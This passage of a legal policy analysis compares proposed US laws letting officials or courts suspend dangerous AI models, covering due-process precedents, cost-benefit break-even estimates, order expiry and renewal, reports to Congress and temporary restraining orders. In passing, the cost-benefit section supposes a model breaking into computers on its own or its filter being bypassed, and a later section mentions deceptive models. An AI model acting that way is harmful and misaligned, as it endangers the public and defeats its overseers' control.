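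| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Aviation emergency orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the holder or developer get a say beforehand? | Yes, unless imminence rules it out | Not required | No, though the FAA must give its reasons |
| Who reviews the order first? | Secretary of Commerce, who may appoint a hearing officer | Secretary of Homeland Security | NTSB |
| How long is there to ask? | 10 days | 48 hours | 48 hours to dispute the emergency |
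| How long does the answer take? | Up to 30 days | Up to five days, with silence as refusal | Up to five days on the emergency and 60 on the appeal |
| Who must prove the case? | Secretary of Commerce | Not specified | FAA, on the full appeal |

A similar review would fill a gap in the FRONTIER Act. While a provisional order is in force, nobody outside Commerce would ordinarily check the Secretary's claim that there was no time for notice. An outside reviewer could assume that Commerce was right about a bypass and ask whether two days' notice would have been too dangerous. In the June dispute, a reviewer could have answered that question without deciding whether Amazon's researchers or Anthropic had interpreted the evidence better.

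The comparison has limits. The NTSB can draw on decades of aviation cases, but the government has no equivalent board for AI. A reviewer who wrongly released a model might also cause more damage than one who wrongly let a pilot fly for another month. Congress could reduce that risk by letting the reviewer restore ordinary service but keep a ban on irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights. A separate agency may still face political pressure. President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025.

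### When the Constitution allows a hearing afterwards

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a person or company of property without due process. Due process usually requires a hearing first, but courts have long made exceptions for emergencies. Judges Lin and Katsas disagreed about whether the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic qualified for this exception.

Courts weigh three factors from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976):

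- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the procedure will produce a wrong decision, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards

George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The Court held that a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because the decision rested largely on medical reports. A claimant who won later also got the lost money back, as the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains. An AI developer would be worse off on both points, because the evidence about its model may be new and disputed, and the FRONTIER Act would not compensate it for lost sales if it won. But the government's interest in preventing mass deaths is much stronger than its interest in saving money on benefits.

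#### Acting before any hearing

The Supreme Court allowed even the destruction of property before a hearing in *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908). City officials wanted to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The company argued that the poultry could safely stay in cold storage during a hearing. The Court still let the city act first, because the owner could sue afterwards and recover damages if the food proved wholesome. That remedy was important to the decision, and the FRONTIER Act lacks it.

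In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), federal officials arranged several seizures of a food supplement because they had probable cause to think its labelling was misleading. They did not claim that the product was dangerous. The Supreme Court held that no hearing was required before the seizures, even though they could damage the business, because the company could contest them in court later. The decision supports issuing a provisional order on incomplete evidence. But the Court considered only property rights, and a judge who thought an AI suspension also restricted speech might require quicker review.

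*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to the FRONTIER Act because it concerned a federal law that let inspectors stop a mine immediately if they found an imminent danger to the public. The Court upheld the law, which let mine operators ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days, with court review after that. The Court also relied on the law's fairly specific standard for inspectors. A vague definition of "imminent" would give an AI developer less protection from a careless decision.

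#### How long can the later hearing wait?

The Court was stricter in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979). New York racing officials suspended the trainer John Barchi for 15 days after his horse tested positive for a drug. The Court allowed them to act on the test before a hearing. But state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing, and it gave officials up to 30 days after one to rule. Barchi could have served the whole suspension before they ruled, and the Court held that this violated due process.

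In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), by contrast, the Court upheld a procedure that could take 90 days. Federal regulators had suspended a bank president, James Mallen, after a grand jury indicted him. The law allowed 30 days to hold a hearing and another 60 to decide. The Court considered the harm from delay, the government's reasons for it and the chance that the original decision was wrong. The indictment mattered because it showed that an independent body had already found probable cause.

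The FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit is well within the period that the Court accepted in *Mallen*, so a general challenge to the hearing's timing would probably fail. A challenge to a particular order could be stronger. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without an outside finding, such as an indictment, or a technical test like the one in *Barchi*. If officials skipped notice without a real emergency and then used the full 30 days, a court might well find that the developer's hearing came too late. A court would have less reason to object if an independent assessor had already confirmed the danger.

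Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a request is answered faster, but the Act guarantees no agency hearing and sets no deadline for the appeals court. An order could therefore remain in force for months before anyone outside Homeland Security examined the facts. The Court's concern in *Barchi* seems to apply here, unless the appeals court acted quickly or Homeland Security voluntarily offered a proper hearing.

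### What it costs to be wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that suspending a model costs its developer $100 million a day, about the daily revenue of a company that takes in $36.5 billion a year. Suppose also that a full suspension would prevent all the harm the model might cause that day. The suspension breaks even when the daily probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm equals $100 million. That probability is 10% for a $1 billion harm and 1% for a $10 billion harm.

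A 10% daily risk is so high that, if it stayed constant, the disaster would more likely than not happen within a week. On these assumptions, suspending a major product to prevent a loss near the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would rarely be worthwhile. The Act's other threshold, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, is similar in financial terms. Federal agencies have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million in cost-benefit studies, so 51 deaths would count as roughly $660 million. For an epidemic that did $1 trillion in damage, the break-even probability would be only 0.01% a day, or about 3.6% over a year.

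The answer also depends on how good the evidence is, who else loses from the suspension and whether a narrower order would work.

| Situation | Break-even for a $1 billion harm | Break-even for a $10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Full suspension, costing $100 million a day | 10% a day | 1% a day |
| The evidence has an even chance of being mistaken | 20% a day if it is correct | 2% a day if it is correct |
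| Other people lose another $50 million a day | 15% a day | 1.5% a day |
| A partial restriction costs $10 million a day and prevents 80% of the harm | 1.25% a day | 0.125% a day |
| Extending that partial restriction to a full suspension | 45% a day | 4.5% a day |

#### Delay and doubtful evidence

Suppose a model has a 2% chance each day of causing $10 billion in harm, after allowing for doubt about the evidence. Waiting five days to give the developer notice would add nearly $1 billion in expected harm but save $500 million in suspension costs. On those figures alone, the government should act immediately. But if the developer could use the five days to show that officials had misread a test, it might prevent a mistaken 30-day suspension costing $3 billion. Notice is therefore most valuable when the developer can quickly check the officials' evidence.

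Now suppose the evidence has an even chance of being right, and the 2% daily risk exists only if it is. The expected harm is then $100 million a day, the same as the cost of suspending the model. A mistaken suspension costs $300 million if a test can settle the question in three days, and $3 billion if the test takes 30. When the first decision is this close, the government can achieve more by testing quickly than by deliberating over whether to act on the first day.

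#### Harm to other people

When a model is suspended, its customers may lose work, and hospitals or utilities may have to use a worse system. If those losses come to $50 million a day, the government needs a 50% higher probability of disaster to justify the order. Since only the developer can ask for a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary may hear only about the developer's losses.

Society can also lose less from a suspension than the developer loses in sales. If customers can easily switch to a rival's model, much of the money moves to another company and the work continues. But if the rival's model has the same dangerous ability, the suspension may prevent little harm. Officials need to check what rival models can do before estimating the losses or the benefits.

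#### Starting with a narrower order

A partial restriction can change the answer more than any of these factors. Suppose blocking a category of biology questions costs $10 million a day and prevents 80% of the expected harm. If the harm would be $10 billion, the block is worthwhile once the daily risk reaches 0.125%. Extending it to a full suspension would cost another $90 million a day and prevent only the remaining 20%, so the daily risk would have to reach 4.5% to justify it. A Secretary with a worrying but unconfirmed test result could therefore have good reason to block the risky use immediately and leave the rest of the model running.

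That calculation assumes the partial restriction works. If the model is breaking into computers on its own, or someone bypasses the filter, blocking one category of questions may prevent almost no harm. Officials would then have to choose between a full suspension and leaving the danger in place while they gather more evidence.

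## How long an order lasts: expiry, renewal and reports to Congress

Officials who suspend a model on incomplete evidence may be wrong, or the developer may fix the problem while the model is offline. A time limit makes them review the case again. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary of Commerce can renew a final order any number of times. The AI Kill Switch Act has no time limit, and press accounts of Anthropic's draft do not mention one.

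The FRONTIER Act periods come from the bill as introduced. Rep. Trahan promised the full text of her updated version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released it. Press reports mention no change to the time limits.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

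Call the day on which the government serves a provisional order day 0. The developer must request a hearing by day 10, and the Secretary's 30 days to decide start when the request arrives. Under the House of Representatives' text, the provisional order lapses on the earliest of these dates:

- day 45
- seven days after the Secretary's decision, if the developer requested a hearing in time
- the day on which the Secretary issues a final order covering the same or substantially similar activity

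The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after making the full written finding. Every final order must therefore follow a provisional one, even if officials have spent months collecting evidence and see no need to hurry. If the developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary must decide that request before issuing the final order. If it hasn't, the Secretary must wait for the request period to end, so the earliest possible date for a final order is day 11.

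A developer can be under an order for at most 135 days before the Secretary has to renew it, because a final order issued on day 45 runs until day 135. An order served on March 1 could therefore last until July 14. If a full suspension costs a developer $100 million a day, 135 days would cost it $13.5 billion. A court might hold that the provisional order ends as day 45 begins, so a careful Secretary would issue the final order on day 44, shortening the maximum to 134 days.

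| What happens | Provisional order ends by | Final order ends by, unless renewed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer requests no hearing | Day 45 | Day 135 |
| It asks on day 0 and the Secretary decides on day 30 | Day 37 | Day 127 |
| It asks on day 5 and the Secretary decides on day 15 | Day 22 | Day 112 |
| It asks on day 5 and the Secretary decides on day 35 | Day 42 | Day 132 |
| It asks on day 10 and the Secretary decides on day 40 | Day 45 | Day 135 |
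| It asks on day 5 and the Secretary has not decided by day 45 | Day 45 | No final order is possible |

#### Asking early

A developer can make the order end sooner by asking for a hearing in the first week. If the Secretary takes the full 30 days to decide, a request on day 0 ends the order eight days earlier than a request on day 8 or later, when the 45-day limit applies first. A quick decision shortens the order much more, because the Secretary has only a week after it to complete the full finding and issue a final order.

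Officials who are ready to rule on day 15 but want another month of testing therefore have a reason to delay the ruling. Congress could remove this incentive by letting the provisional order run to day 45 if the Secretary rules against the developer, and ending it immediately if the developer wins. The current draft applies the same seven days to both results. The Secretary can set the order aside immediately after a hearing, but the bill does not expressly require this when the evidence proves inadequate.

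The developer has its own reason to wait, since requesting a hearing early leaves less time to test the model and prepare an answer. But a developer usually can't go to court until there is a final order, so one that expects to lose the hearing may want the Secretary's decision as soon as possible.

The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, so they would have ended before a provisional order expired. If Anthropic had requested a hearing on day 10, the Secretary could have waited until day 40 to decide, about three weeks after both models were available again. If developers can usually fix a problem that quickly, most suspensions may end before anyone rules on whether they were justified.

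#### Missing the deadline

The bill has no immediate penalty for a Secretary who takes more than 30 days to decide. If the developer asks for a hearing on day 5 and has no decision by day 35, the provisional order continues until day 45, because the seven-day countdown starts only with a decision. If the Secretary had decided on day 35, the government would have had only until day 42, three days less.

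If a hearing request is still undecided on day 45, the provisional order lapses and the developer can restart the model, because the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the request is decided. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. A late decision on day 43 would probably still allow the suspension to continue, because the bill requires a decision before the final order but does not require it to be on time.

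This gives officials a strong reason to decide, but the result would be harsh if the model were dangerous and the delay had nothing to do with the evidence. The federal government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, almost as long as a provisional order would. Agencies can continue work that protects human life during a shutdown, but the people needed to run a hearing or test a model might not all be available. Congress could let a judge extend a provisional order once, for perhaps ten days, if the Secretary had a good reason for the delay.

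### Renewal

The Secretary can renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time. Each renewal requires a new written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, made before the order lapses and based on the facts at that time. If the Secretary has published relevant test methods, officials must apply them again. If every step took the maximum time allowed, one final order and three renewals would keep a model off the market for a full year.

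The developer has no right to a hearing on a renewal, because the expedited hearing is available only for a provisional order. By day 135, that hearing may be more than three months old. The developer may have built new safeguards since then, and the government may be relying on tests that the developer has never seen.

The developer can also apply for the order to be lifted, and it can challenge each renewal in court as it could the original final order. A well-advised company would probably apply about two weeks before the order was due to lapse, so that the Secretary had to give a written answer just before deciding on renewal. But neither route guarantees a chance to question the evidence before the renewal takes effect.

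The case for renewing an order without a hearing is weak. A provisional order may have to be issued before there is time for a hearing, but the Secretary knows the date of a renewal 90 days ahead. Congress could require the Secretary to issue a proposed finding 45 days before the order lapses and hold a hearing within the next 30 days. A Secretary with new and urgent evidence could renew the order once before holding the hearing, provided that the hearing followed promptly.

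To renew an order, the Secretary must make a new finding that the developer's activity "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a model it has switched off presents no risk. A court would probably reject this argument, because accepting it would make every order that worked impossible to renew. Congress could rule the argument out by basing renewal on what would happen if the order ended, which is already the test for lifting one.

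### Ending an order early

The Secretary must lift a provisional or final order once the developer has met its conditions or the risk has gone, even if the developer hasn't applied to have it lifted.

Requiring the Secretary to lift an order when the risk is gone is useful if the original conditions prove to be wrong. Suppose an order requires a filter that blocks 99% of attempts to get help with a pathogen. The developer can reach only 97%, but new tests show that the model's instructions for the pathogen don't work. The Secretary would have to lift the order even though the developer hasn't met the condition, because the danger never existed. Requiring the Secretary to lift an order when the developer has met the conditions protects the developer if officials then think of something else to ask for. If officials have found a separate danger, they can issue another provisional order based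 on the new facts.

When a developer applies to have an order lifted, the Secretary has 14 days to answer in writing and explain any refusal. The Secretary can summarily refuse later applications about the same order unless they rest largely on facts that are new or were not reasonably available before. The bill does not specify what happens if the Secretary ignores the 14-day limit, so the order continues.

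It also does not specify who has to prove that the danger has gone. The Secretary has the burden of proof at the hearing on a provisional order, but an official could easily put it on the developer when the developer applies to have an order lifted. Who has the burden would matter most when the tests are inconclusive.

#### No second provisional order on the same facts

The FRONTIER Act bars a second provisional order against the same developer for substantially similar activity unless the order rests on "materially different" facts and circumstances. Without this rule, the Secretary could get around the 45-day limit by issuing one provisional order after another.

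A newly discovered bypass would clearly count as a different fact, but it is less clear whether better evidence of the original danger would. Suppose the first order relied on one laboratory's test and lapsed, and a second laboratory then confirmed the result. If any new test counted, officials could restart the time limit whenever they liked by running another. But the government might be unable to act on proof it had lacked the first time if only a new danger counted. A sensible compromise would be to accept new evidence that the Secretary could not reasonably have obtained during the first order. The bill already uses a similar rule for a developer's repeated applications.

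The bar also makes it hard to replace a final order that lapsed because the Secretary forgot to renew it. Before issuing another final order, the Secretary needs a new provisional order, which may not rest on the same facts.

### The other two drafts

The AI Kill Switch Act sets no expiry date for orders, no renewal procedure and no duty to lift an order when the danger ends. Under the U.S. House text, the company's deadlines for seeking reconsideration and court review both run from the day of the order. An order could still be in force two years later, long after both deadlines had passed. The company could ask the Secretary to look at the order again, but the bill would not require the Secretary to answer.

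The company's best argument would be that an order must be proportionate to the incident. A full shutdown may be proportionate on the day after an attack and excessive once the developer has fixed the cause. But the bill applies this test when the Secretary gives the order and does not require anyone to repeat it. Adding a 90-day limit and a duty to lift unnecessary orders would fix most of the problem without slowing the first response.

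CNA's and Stanciuc's accounts of Anthropic's draft do not mention how long a judge's suspension order would last. The judge might set an end date or leave the order open. A company bound by an open-ended injunction can ordinarily ask a federal court to change or end it when circumstances change, so if the draft sets no time limit, that would matter less than it does in the Kill Switch Act.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described the aim as blocking models with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, in a statement that appears in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. If that is the aim, a suspension should end once the safeguards are good enough. It would still be better to set a date on which Commerce must return to the judge, because the developer may be unable to prove its safeguards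 are adequate without knowing what the government would accept.

### How older emergency powers handle time

In American law, time limits on emergency powers range from ten days to no limit at all. The length of the first period has often mattered less than what officials must do to keep the power in force after it ends.

#### Trading suspensions

Federal law let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspend trading in a stock for up to ten days without a hearing. The SEC treated this as a power to suspend trading for as long as it wanted, by issuing a new order each time the old one expired. These repeated orders kept the shares of Canadian Javelin, a mining company, off the market from November 1973 to January 1975.

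An investor named Samuel Sloan challenged the practice, and in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour. The SEC could not issue consecutive orders based on a single set of circumstances, even if it reconsidered the need for a suspension every ten days. For a longer suspension, it had to give the company notice and a hearing.

The FRONTIER Act's bar on repeated provisional orders follows nearly the same rule. *Sloan* would not prevent the Secretary from renewing a final order, because the Act expressly authorises renewals and the securities law did not. But the Court's reasoning counts against the Act's renewal procedure as a matter of policy, because the SEC had also made a new determination each time and the affected investors still had no proper chance to dispute it.

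#### Pesticides

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can suspend a pesticide immediately in an emergency, before notifying the company that registered it. If the agency has not already begun proceedings to cancel the registration, the emergency order expires unless the agency gives notice within 90 days that it intends to cancel. Once it gives notice, the suspension can continue during the slower cancellation proceedings.

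The EPA used this power in August 2024 against the weedkiller DCPA because exposure during pregnancy could harm unborn babies. It was the agency's first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. The manufacturer then gave up its registrations, and the EPA completed the cancellation in October, within the 90 days.

Giving the agency time to begin a proper case is a better use of a time limit than simple renewal, and the company knows that the case is coming. The FRONTIER Act has no ordinary procedure for keeping a dangerous model off the market, so the Secretary would have to keep renewing an emergency order even if the danger had become permanent. By the third renewal, officials would be calling the risk "imminent" more than ten months after they first acted on it. Congress could create a slower proceeding for such models and require the Secretary to start it before a second renewal.

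#### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, after two crashes killed 346 people. The order had no fixed end date. The agency lifted it on November 18, 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software involved in both crashes and the FAA approved new pilot training.

The grounding lasted 616 days. Under the FRONTIER Act's slowest timetable, the same period would have required a provisional order, a final order and six renewals. Six new findings probably would not have made passengers safer, since everyone knew the aircraft needed a repair that Boeing had not finished. But the agency might have had to explain more often what was still missing.

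The case shows that officials sometimes lift an open-ended order. But Boeing, the airlines and their passengers all wanted the aircraft back, which put steady pressure on the FAA to lift its order. A small AI developer might not have as many allies. The danger from the aircraft was also unusually easy to establish, because two had already crashed.

#### National emergencies

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, partly because earlier presidents had left emergencies running for decades. An emergency under the Act ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it. The president does not have to publish evidence or answer objections.

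Presidents have declared about 90 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act, and more than 40 were still in force in 2025. The oldest dates from November 1979, when President Carter declared an emergency over the hostage crisis in Iran. His successors have renewed it every year, although the hostages came home in January 1981. Many of these emergencies are now the legal basis for long-running sanctions, so a renewal may reflect a considered policy. Even so, the annual renewal requirement has not limited emergency powers to short crises.

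| Power | First time limit | What officials must do to continue |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | 45 days at most | Issue a final order on a full finding |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | 90 days | Make a new written finding every 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Nothing |
| Trading suspension in *Sloan* | 10 days | Use another procedure, unless the circumstances are new |
| Emergency pesticide suspension | 90 days | Begin cancellation proceedings |
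| 737 MAX grounding | None | Nothing |
| National emergency | One year | Publish a notice |

### Should orders expire automatically?

The argument for automatic expiry has four premises:

1. Officials will issue some emergency orders on evidence that later proves wrong, or against dangers that later pass.
2. Officials who have issued an order tend to leave it in place unless something makes them reconsider.
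3. A fixed expiry date makes them reconsider, because the order ends if they do nothing.
4. They can still renew an order in time if the danger remains.

If all four claims are true, orders should expire unless officials renew them. The first is hard to dispute, since provisional orders are meant to let officials act before the evidence is complete. The others are less certain.

#### Do officials leave orders in place?

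Even careful officials will probably be slow to lift an order, because they may take the blame for a disaster if they lift it too early. If they keep it too long, the losses fall mostly on other people, and nobody can be sure that the model would have been safe.

The June 2026 export controls had no expiry date, but Commerce ended them once Anthropic had built a new filter. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation also had no expiry date, and one of its two legal bases was still in effect more than six months later, although Anthropic had strongly disputed the designation throughout. The difference may be that Commerce wanted a particular technical problem fixed, while the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about the terms of a contract. An expiry date is most useful in disputes like the Pentagon's, where no technical fix will settle the matter and officials may not want to admit a mistake.

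An expiry date also limits misuse without delaying the first order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, considers the emergency power in Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act's, but accepts that a weaker power might make sense if Congress distrusts the executive branch. His comments are reproduced in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. A short limit would address part of that concern, though a vindictive Secretary could do a lot of damage in 45 days.

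#### What if the danger outlasts the clock?

Critics of a fixed limit can reasonably say that its length has nothing to do with the danger. A model that can guide someone through making a pathogen will still be able to do so on day 136. A bad filter might take three days to replace, while there may be no known way to make a deceptive model reliable.

Unlimited renewal answers most of this objection, because the order ends only if the Secretary cannot or does not make a new finding. The remaining risk is that the Secretary fails to renew the order for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a vacancy, a government shutdown or a mistake about dates. For most models that risk would be tolerable, since the developer would probably know about the danger and have its own reasons not to restart the model.

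A lapse is less tolerable if the developer could then do something irreversible, such as publishing the model's weights. Congress could keep a ban on publication in force for 30 days after the rest of an order lapses. This would be a small burden on a developer that normally sells access through its own servers.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an expiry date seems unlikely to encourage many companies to wait instead of fixing their models. A developer losing millions of dollars a day would have to bet that the Secretary would not renew the order, when meeting its conditions could end it much sooner.

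#### Will renewal become routine?

The national emergencies are strong evidence that yearly renewal can become routine. If a renewal deadline always made presidents reconsider whether an emergency was still needed, they would have ended many more of them. Officials can copy last year's notice and change the date, and a yearly deadline does little if nobody expects them to defend the decision to renew.

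The FRONTIER Act requires considerably more for renewal. Rep. Trahan's office stresses that an order can be renewed "only on a fresh finding". The Secretary must support that finding with current facts, publish it and be ready to defend it in court. An AI developer would also have far more reason to contest a renewal than most people have to contest a sanctions emergency. So the comparison probably overstates the danger.

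When an order came up for renewal, the same Secretary would judge his or her own earlier decision, without a hearing, and could describe the old evidence in new words. A useful renewal would state which tests officials had run since the last order, what the developer had changed and why the change was not enough. If officials had run no tests in 90 days, they would have to say so. Congress could also require stronger evidence for each renewal, starting with proof that the danger is more likely than not to be real and rising to clear and convincing evidence.

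The argument for expiry therefore holds only if renewing an order takes real effort. The FRONTIER Act's 90 days seem a reasonable deadline for producing better evidence. Without a hearing on renewals, developers would have to go to court to find out whether the evidence had improved.

### Could Congress decide on renewals?

Another way to stop routine renewals is to take the decision away from the official who issued the order. Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, proposed this for emergency powers used after terrorist attacks in his article *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The president could use the powers for a week or two without Congress's approval. A majority in Congress could then extend them for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, the one after that 70%, and every later one 80%.

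Ackerman expects a real emergency to persuade people of different parties, and support for an unnecessary one to shrink. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal lets a growing minority end an unnecessary emergency. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

If every member of the new Congress votes in January, an extension that requires 60% support would need 261 votes in the House and 60 in the Senate, so the Democrats would probably need some Republican support. If an extension required 80%, any 88 representatives or 21 senators could end a suspension by voting against extending it.

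That may be a good rule for detaining people without trial, which was Ackerman's main concern. It is riskier for suspending a dangerous model, because a large AI company could concentrate its lobbying on a few dozen members of Congress, and the danger might be just as great after eight months as on the first day. Congress is also badly placed to judge whether a filter works, because members would depend on the officials whose decision they were meant to check.

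#### Why Congress cannot simply veto an order

Congress might prefer to let the Secretary renew orders but keep a right to cancel them. The Supreme Court made this difficult in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and the Attorney General had suspended his deportation. The immigration law let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision on its own, and the House did so in his case.

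The Court held the legislative veto unconstitutional. When Congress changes someone's legal rights, it must pass a measure through both chambers and present it to the president, who can veto it. A clause letting either chamber cancel a suspension order by resolution would have the same defect, as would one letting both chambers do so without presenting the resolution to the president.

The National Emergencies Act originally let both chambers end an emergency by a resolution that did not go to the president. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature or veto. Both chambers voted twice in 2019 to end President Trump's emergency over the southern border. He vetoed both resolutions, and neither got the two-thirds majority needed to override him. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023 with a joint resolution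 that President Biden signed.

Under *Chadha*, Congress can still provide that orders expire unless a new law extends them. Either chamber could then end a suspension by not passing the extension. The president could also end it by vetoing the extension, although a president who disagreed with the Secretary could usually get the order lifted more easily.

Ackerman's higher majorities would be harder to secure in a statute. Each chamber can change its own rules, and a later Congress could probably extend an order by ordinary law with a simple majority. A company might also challenge a law aimed at its model as a bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. In 2018, the D.C. Circuit rejected such a challenge to a law barring federal agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus software, because it saw the ban as protection for government systems. An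 extension based on safety would also have a good chance of surviving one.

For individual orders, a hearing before someone outside the Commerce Department would be more practical than a vote in Congress. A vote would make more sense if the Secretary wanted to suspend many companies' models at once or keep one offline for years, because those decisions are much closer to general policy.

### Reports to Congress and the public

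Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must send Congress a copy of every order and renewal within three days. A final order or renewal must come with the written finding, and a provisional order with its preliminary basis. The Secretary must also include any technical assessment and, if the developer had no notice, the explanation for not giving notice. These documents go to the Commerce Committee in the Senate, the Energy and Commerce Committee in the House and the Judiciary Committee in each chamber.

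Congress must also receive notice within seven days if an order ends, or if the Secretary or a court limits or suspends it, and the notice must explain why. At least twice a year, the Secretary must report on all orders, hearings and court cases, and on any changes to the published test methods. The reports should be unclassified as far as practicable but can have classified annexes. The intelligence committees are not among the listed recipients, which is odd because the power may often depend on secret evidence.

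These duties give Congress early warning but no direct control. Members could hold hearings, question the Secretary, cut a budget or start work on a law. The six-monthly reports could be especially useful for spotting patterns, such as a Secretary repeatedly suspending models without notice and letting the orders lapse before any court can review them.

The public would learn less, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders or refusals to lift one. The public would therefore find out about a provisional order that the Secretary lifts early, but might not find out about one that runs its full 45 days. Customers would notice if a popular service went offline, but probably not if an order restricted only a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

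Some secrecy is reasonable at first, because an order may describe a bypass that still works. But the Secretary can already remove sensitive details from published orders, including trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, as long as the published version explains what kind of material is missing and why. The same rule could apply to provisional orders, with a short delay if revealing that the order exists would help an attacker. The bill should also set a deadline for publication, because without one the Secretary could publish a 90-day order after it had ended.

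The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress on the incident, the determination behind the order, the actions ordered and the company involved. It sets no deadline for the report, and it would not require the Secretary to publish the order or tell Congress when it ended, so members might have to ask whether a shutdown was still in force.

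## Whether a court must approve the order first

Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, an official can order a developer to suspend a model, and a court may review the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the official must first get a judge's approval. The choice matters most in the first few days, when waiting for a court may leave a dangerous model running, and acting before a court has reviewed the order may take a harmless one offline.

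### Anthropic's court-first procedure

Under Anthropic's draft, a suspension would normally take four steps:

1. An outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds an imminent risk of a kind the draft lists, and reports it within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
2. Commerce makes its own determination that the model poses that risk, with detailed reasons.
3. Commerce asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
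4. A judge grants or refuses the request. The order can stop a developer's internal use as well as a public release.

The first step looks weaker than its equivalent in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves without needing a licence or meeting set standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete to offer developers the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. A judge might also give little weight to a warning from an evaluator whose competence nobody has checked.

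The judge would decide every question, including whether the danger existed, "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. In many lawsuits against agencies, by contrast, a judge decides only whether the official's conclusion was reasonable.

Published accounts of the draft do not name a standard of proof. The usual standard in civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence, which would require Commerce to show that an imminent risk more likely than not existed. That is easier than showing that a disaster would more likely than not happen. A judge could confuse the two, so the draft should state the difference.

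Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considers the overall burden absurdly high. In comments quoted by thezvi, he objects that Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. He also points out that the judge must consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public, but is not told to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

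The second complaint is probably less serious than it looks. A judge would consider harm to the developer only after Commerce had presented evidence of a threatened catastrophe, and would be unlikely to forget that evidence. Still, a judge could take the one-sided instruction to mean that Congress wanted suspensions to be rare. If Anthropic didn't intend that, it would lose nothing by adding the harm from inaction to the list.

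The same accounts mention no deadline for the judge to rule and no special order that Commerce could obtain before the developer had a chance to respond. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino says the company wants courts to "act quickly in an emergency". Commerce could probably use the ordinary federal rules on temporary restraining orders to seek a quick order, unless the draft excludes them.

Anthropic has proposed a similar procedure for California. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a letter of October 15 in which the company suggested that evaluators report to the state's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model's release, internal use or further development. This proposal seems to conflict with the federal draft, which, according to Hashim, would prevent state courts from suspending a model on grounds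 of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state law, so the conflict may not last.

### How fast a judge can act

A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short-term court order that keeps things as they are, or stops a threatened harm, until the judge can hold a hearing. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue one without hearing the other side if a sworn statement gives specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. The applicant's lawyer must also explain any efforts to give notice and why the court should not require notice.

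A temporary restraining order (TRO) issued without notice lasts up to 14 days. The judge can extend it once for the same period if there is good reason, or for longer if the restrained party agrees. That party can ask the judge to end the TRO on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows. To keep the restriction in place after the TRO expires, the party that asked for it needs a preliminary injunction, which requires notice and usually a hearing.

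Federal judges can issue emergency orders overnight. In November 1971, still air trapped dangerous levels of smoke over Birmingham, Alabama. At the time, the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to go to court in such an emergency. In the early hours of November 18, a federal judge signed a temporary restraining order that restricted 23 companies, including U.S. Steel. The weather soon cleared the air, and the plants returned to normal operations.

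Judges have also acted quickly on secret and highly technical evidence. In March 1979 the federal government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Judge Robert Warren issued a TRO almost immediately and a preliminary injunction on March 26, a little over two weeks later. He feared that wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published similar information.

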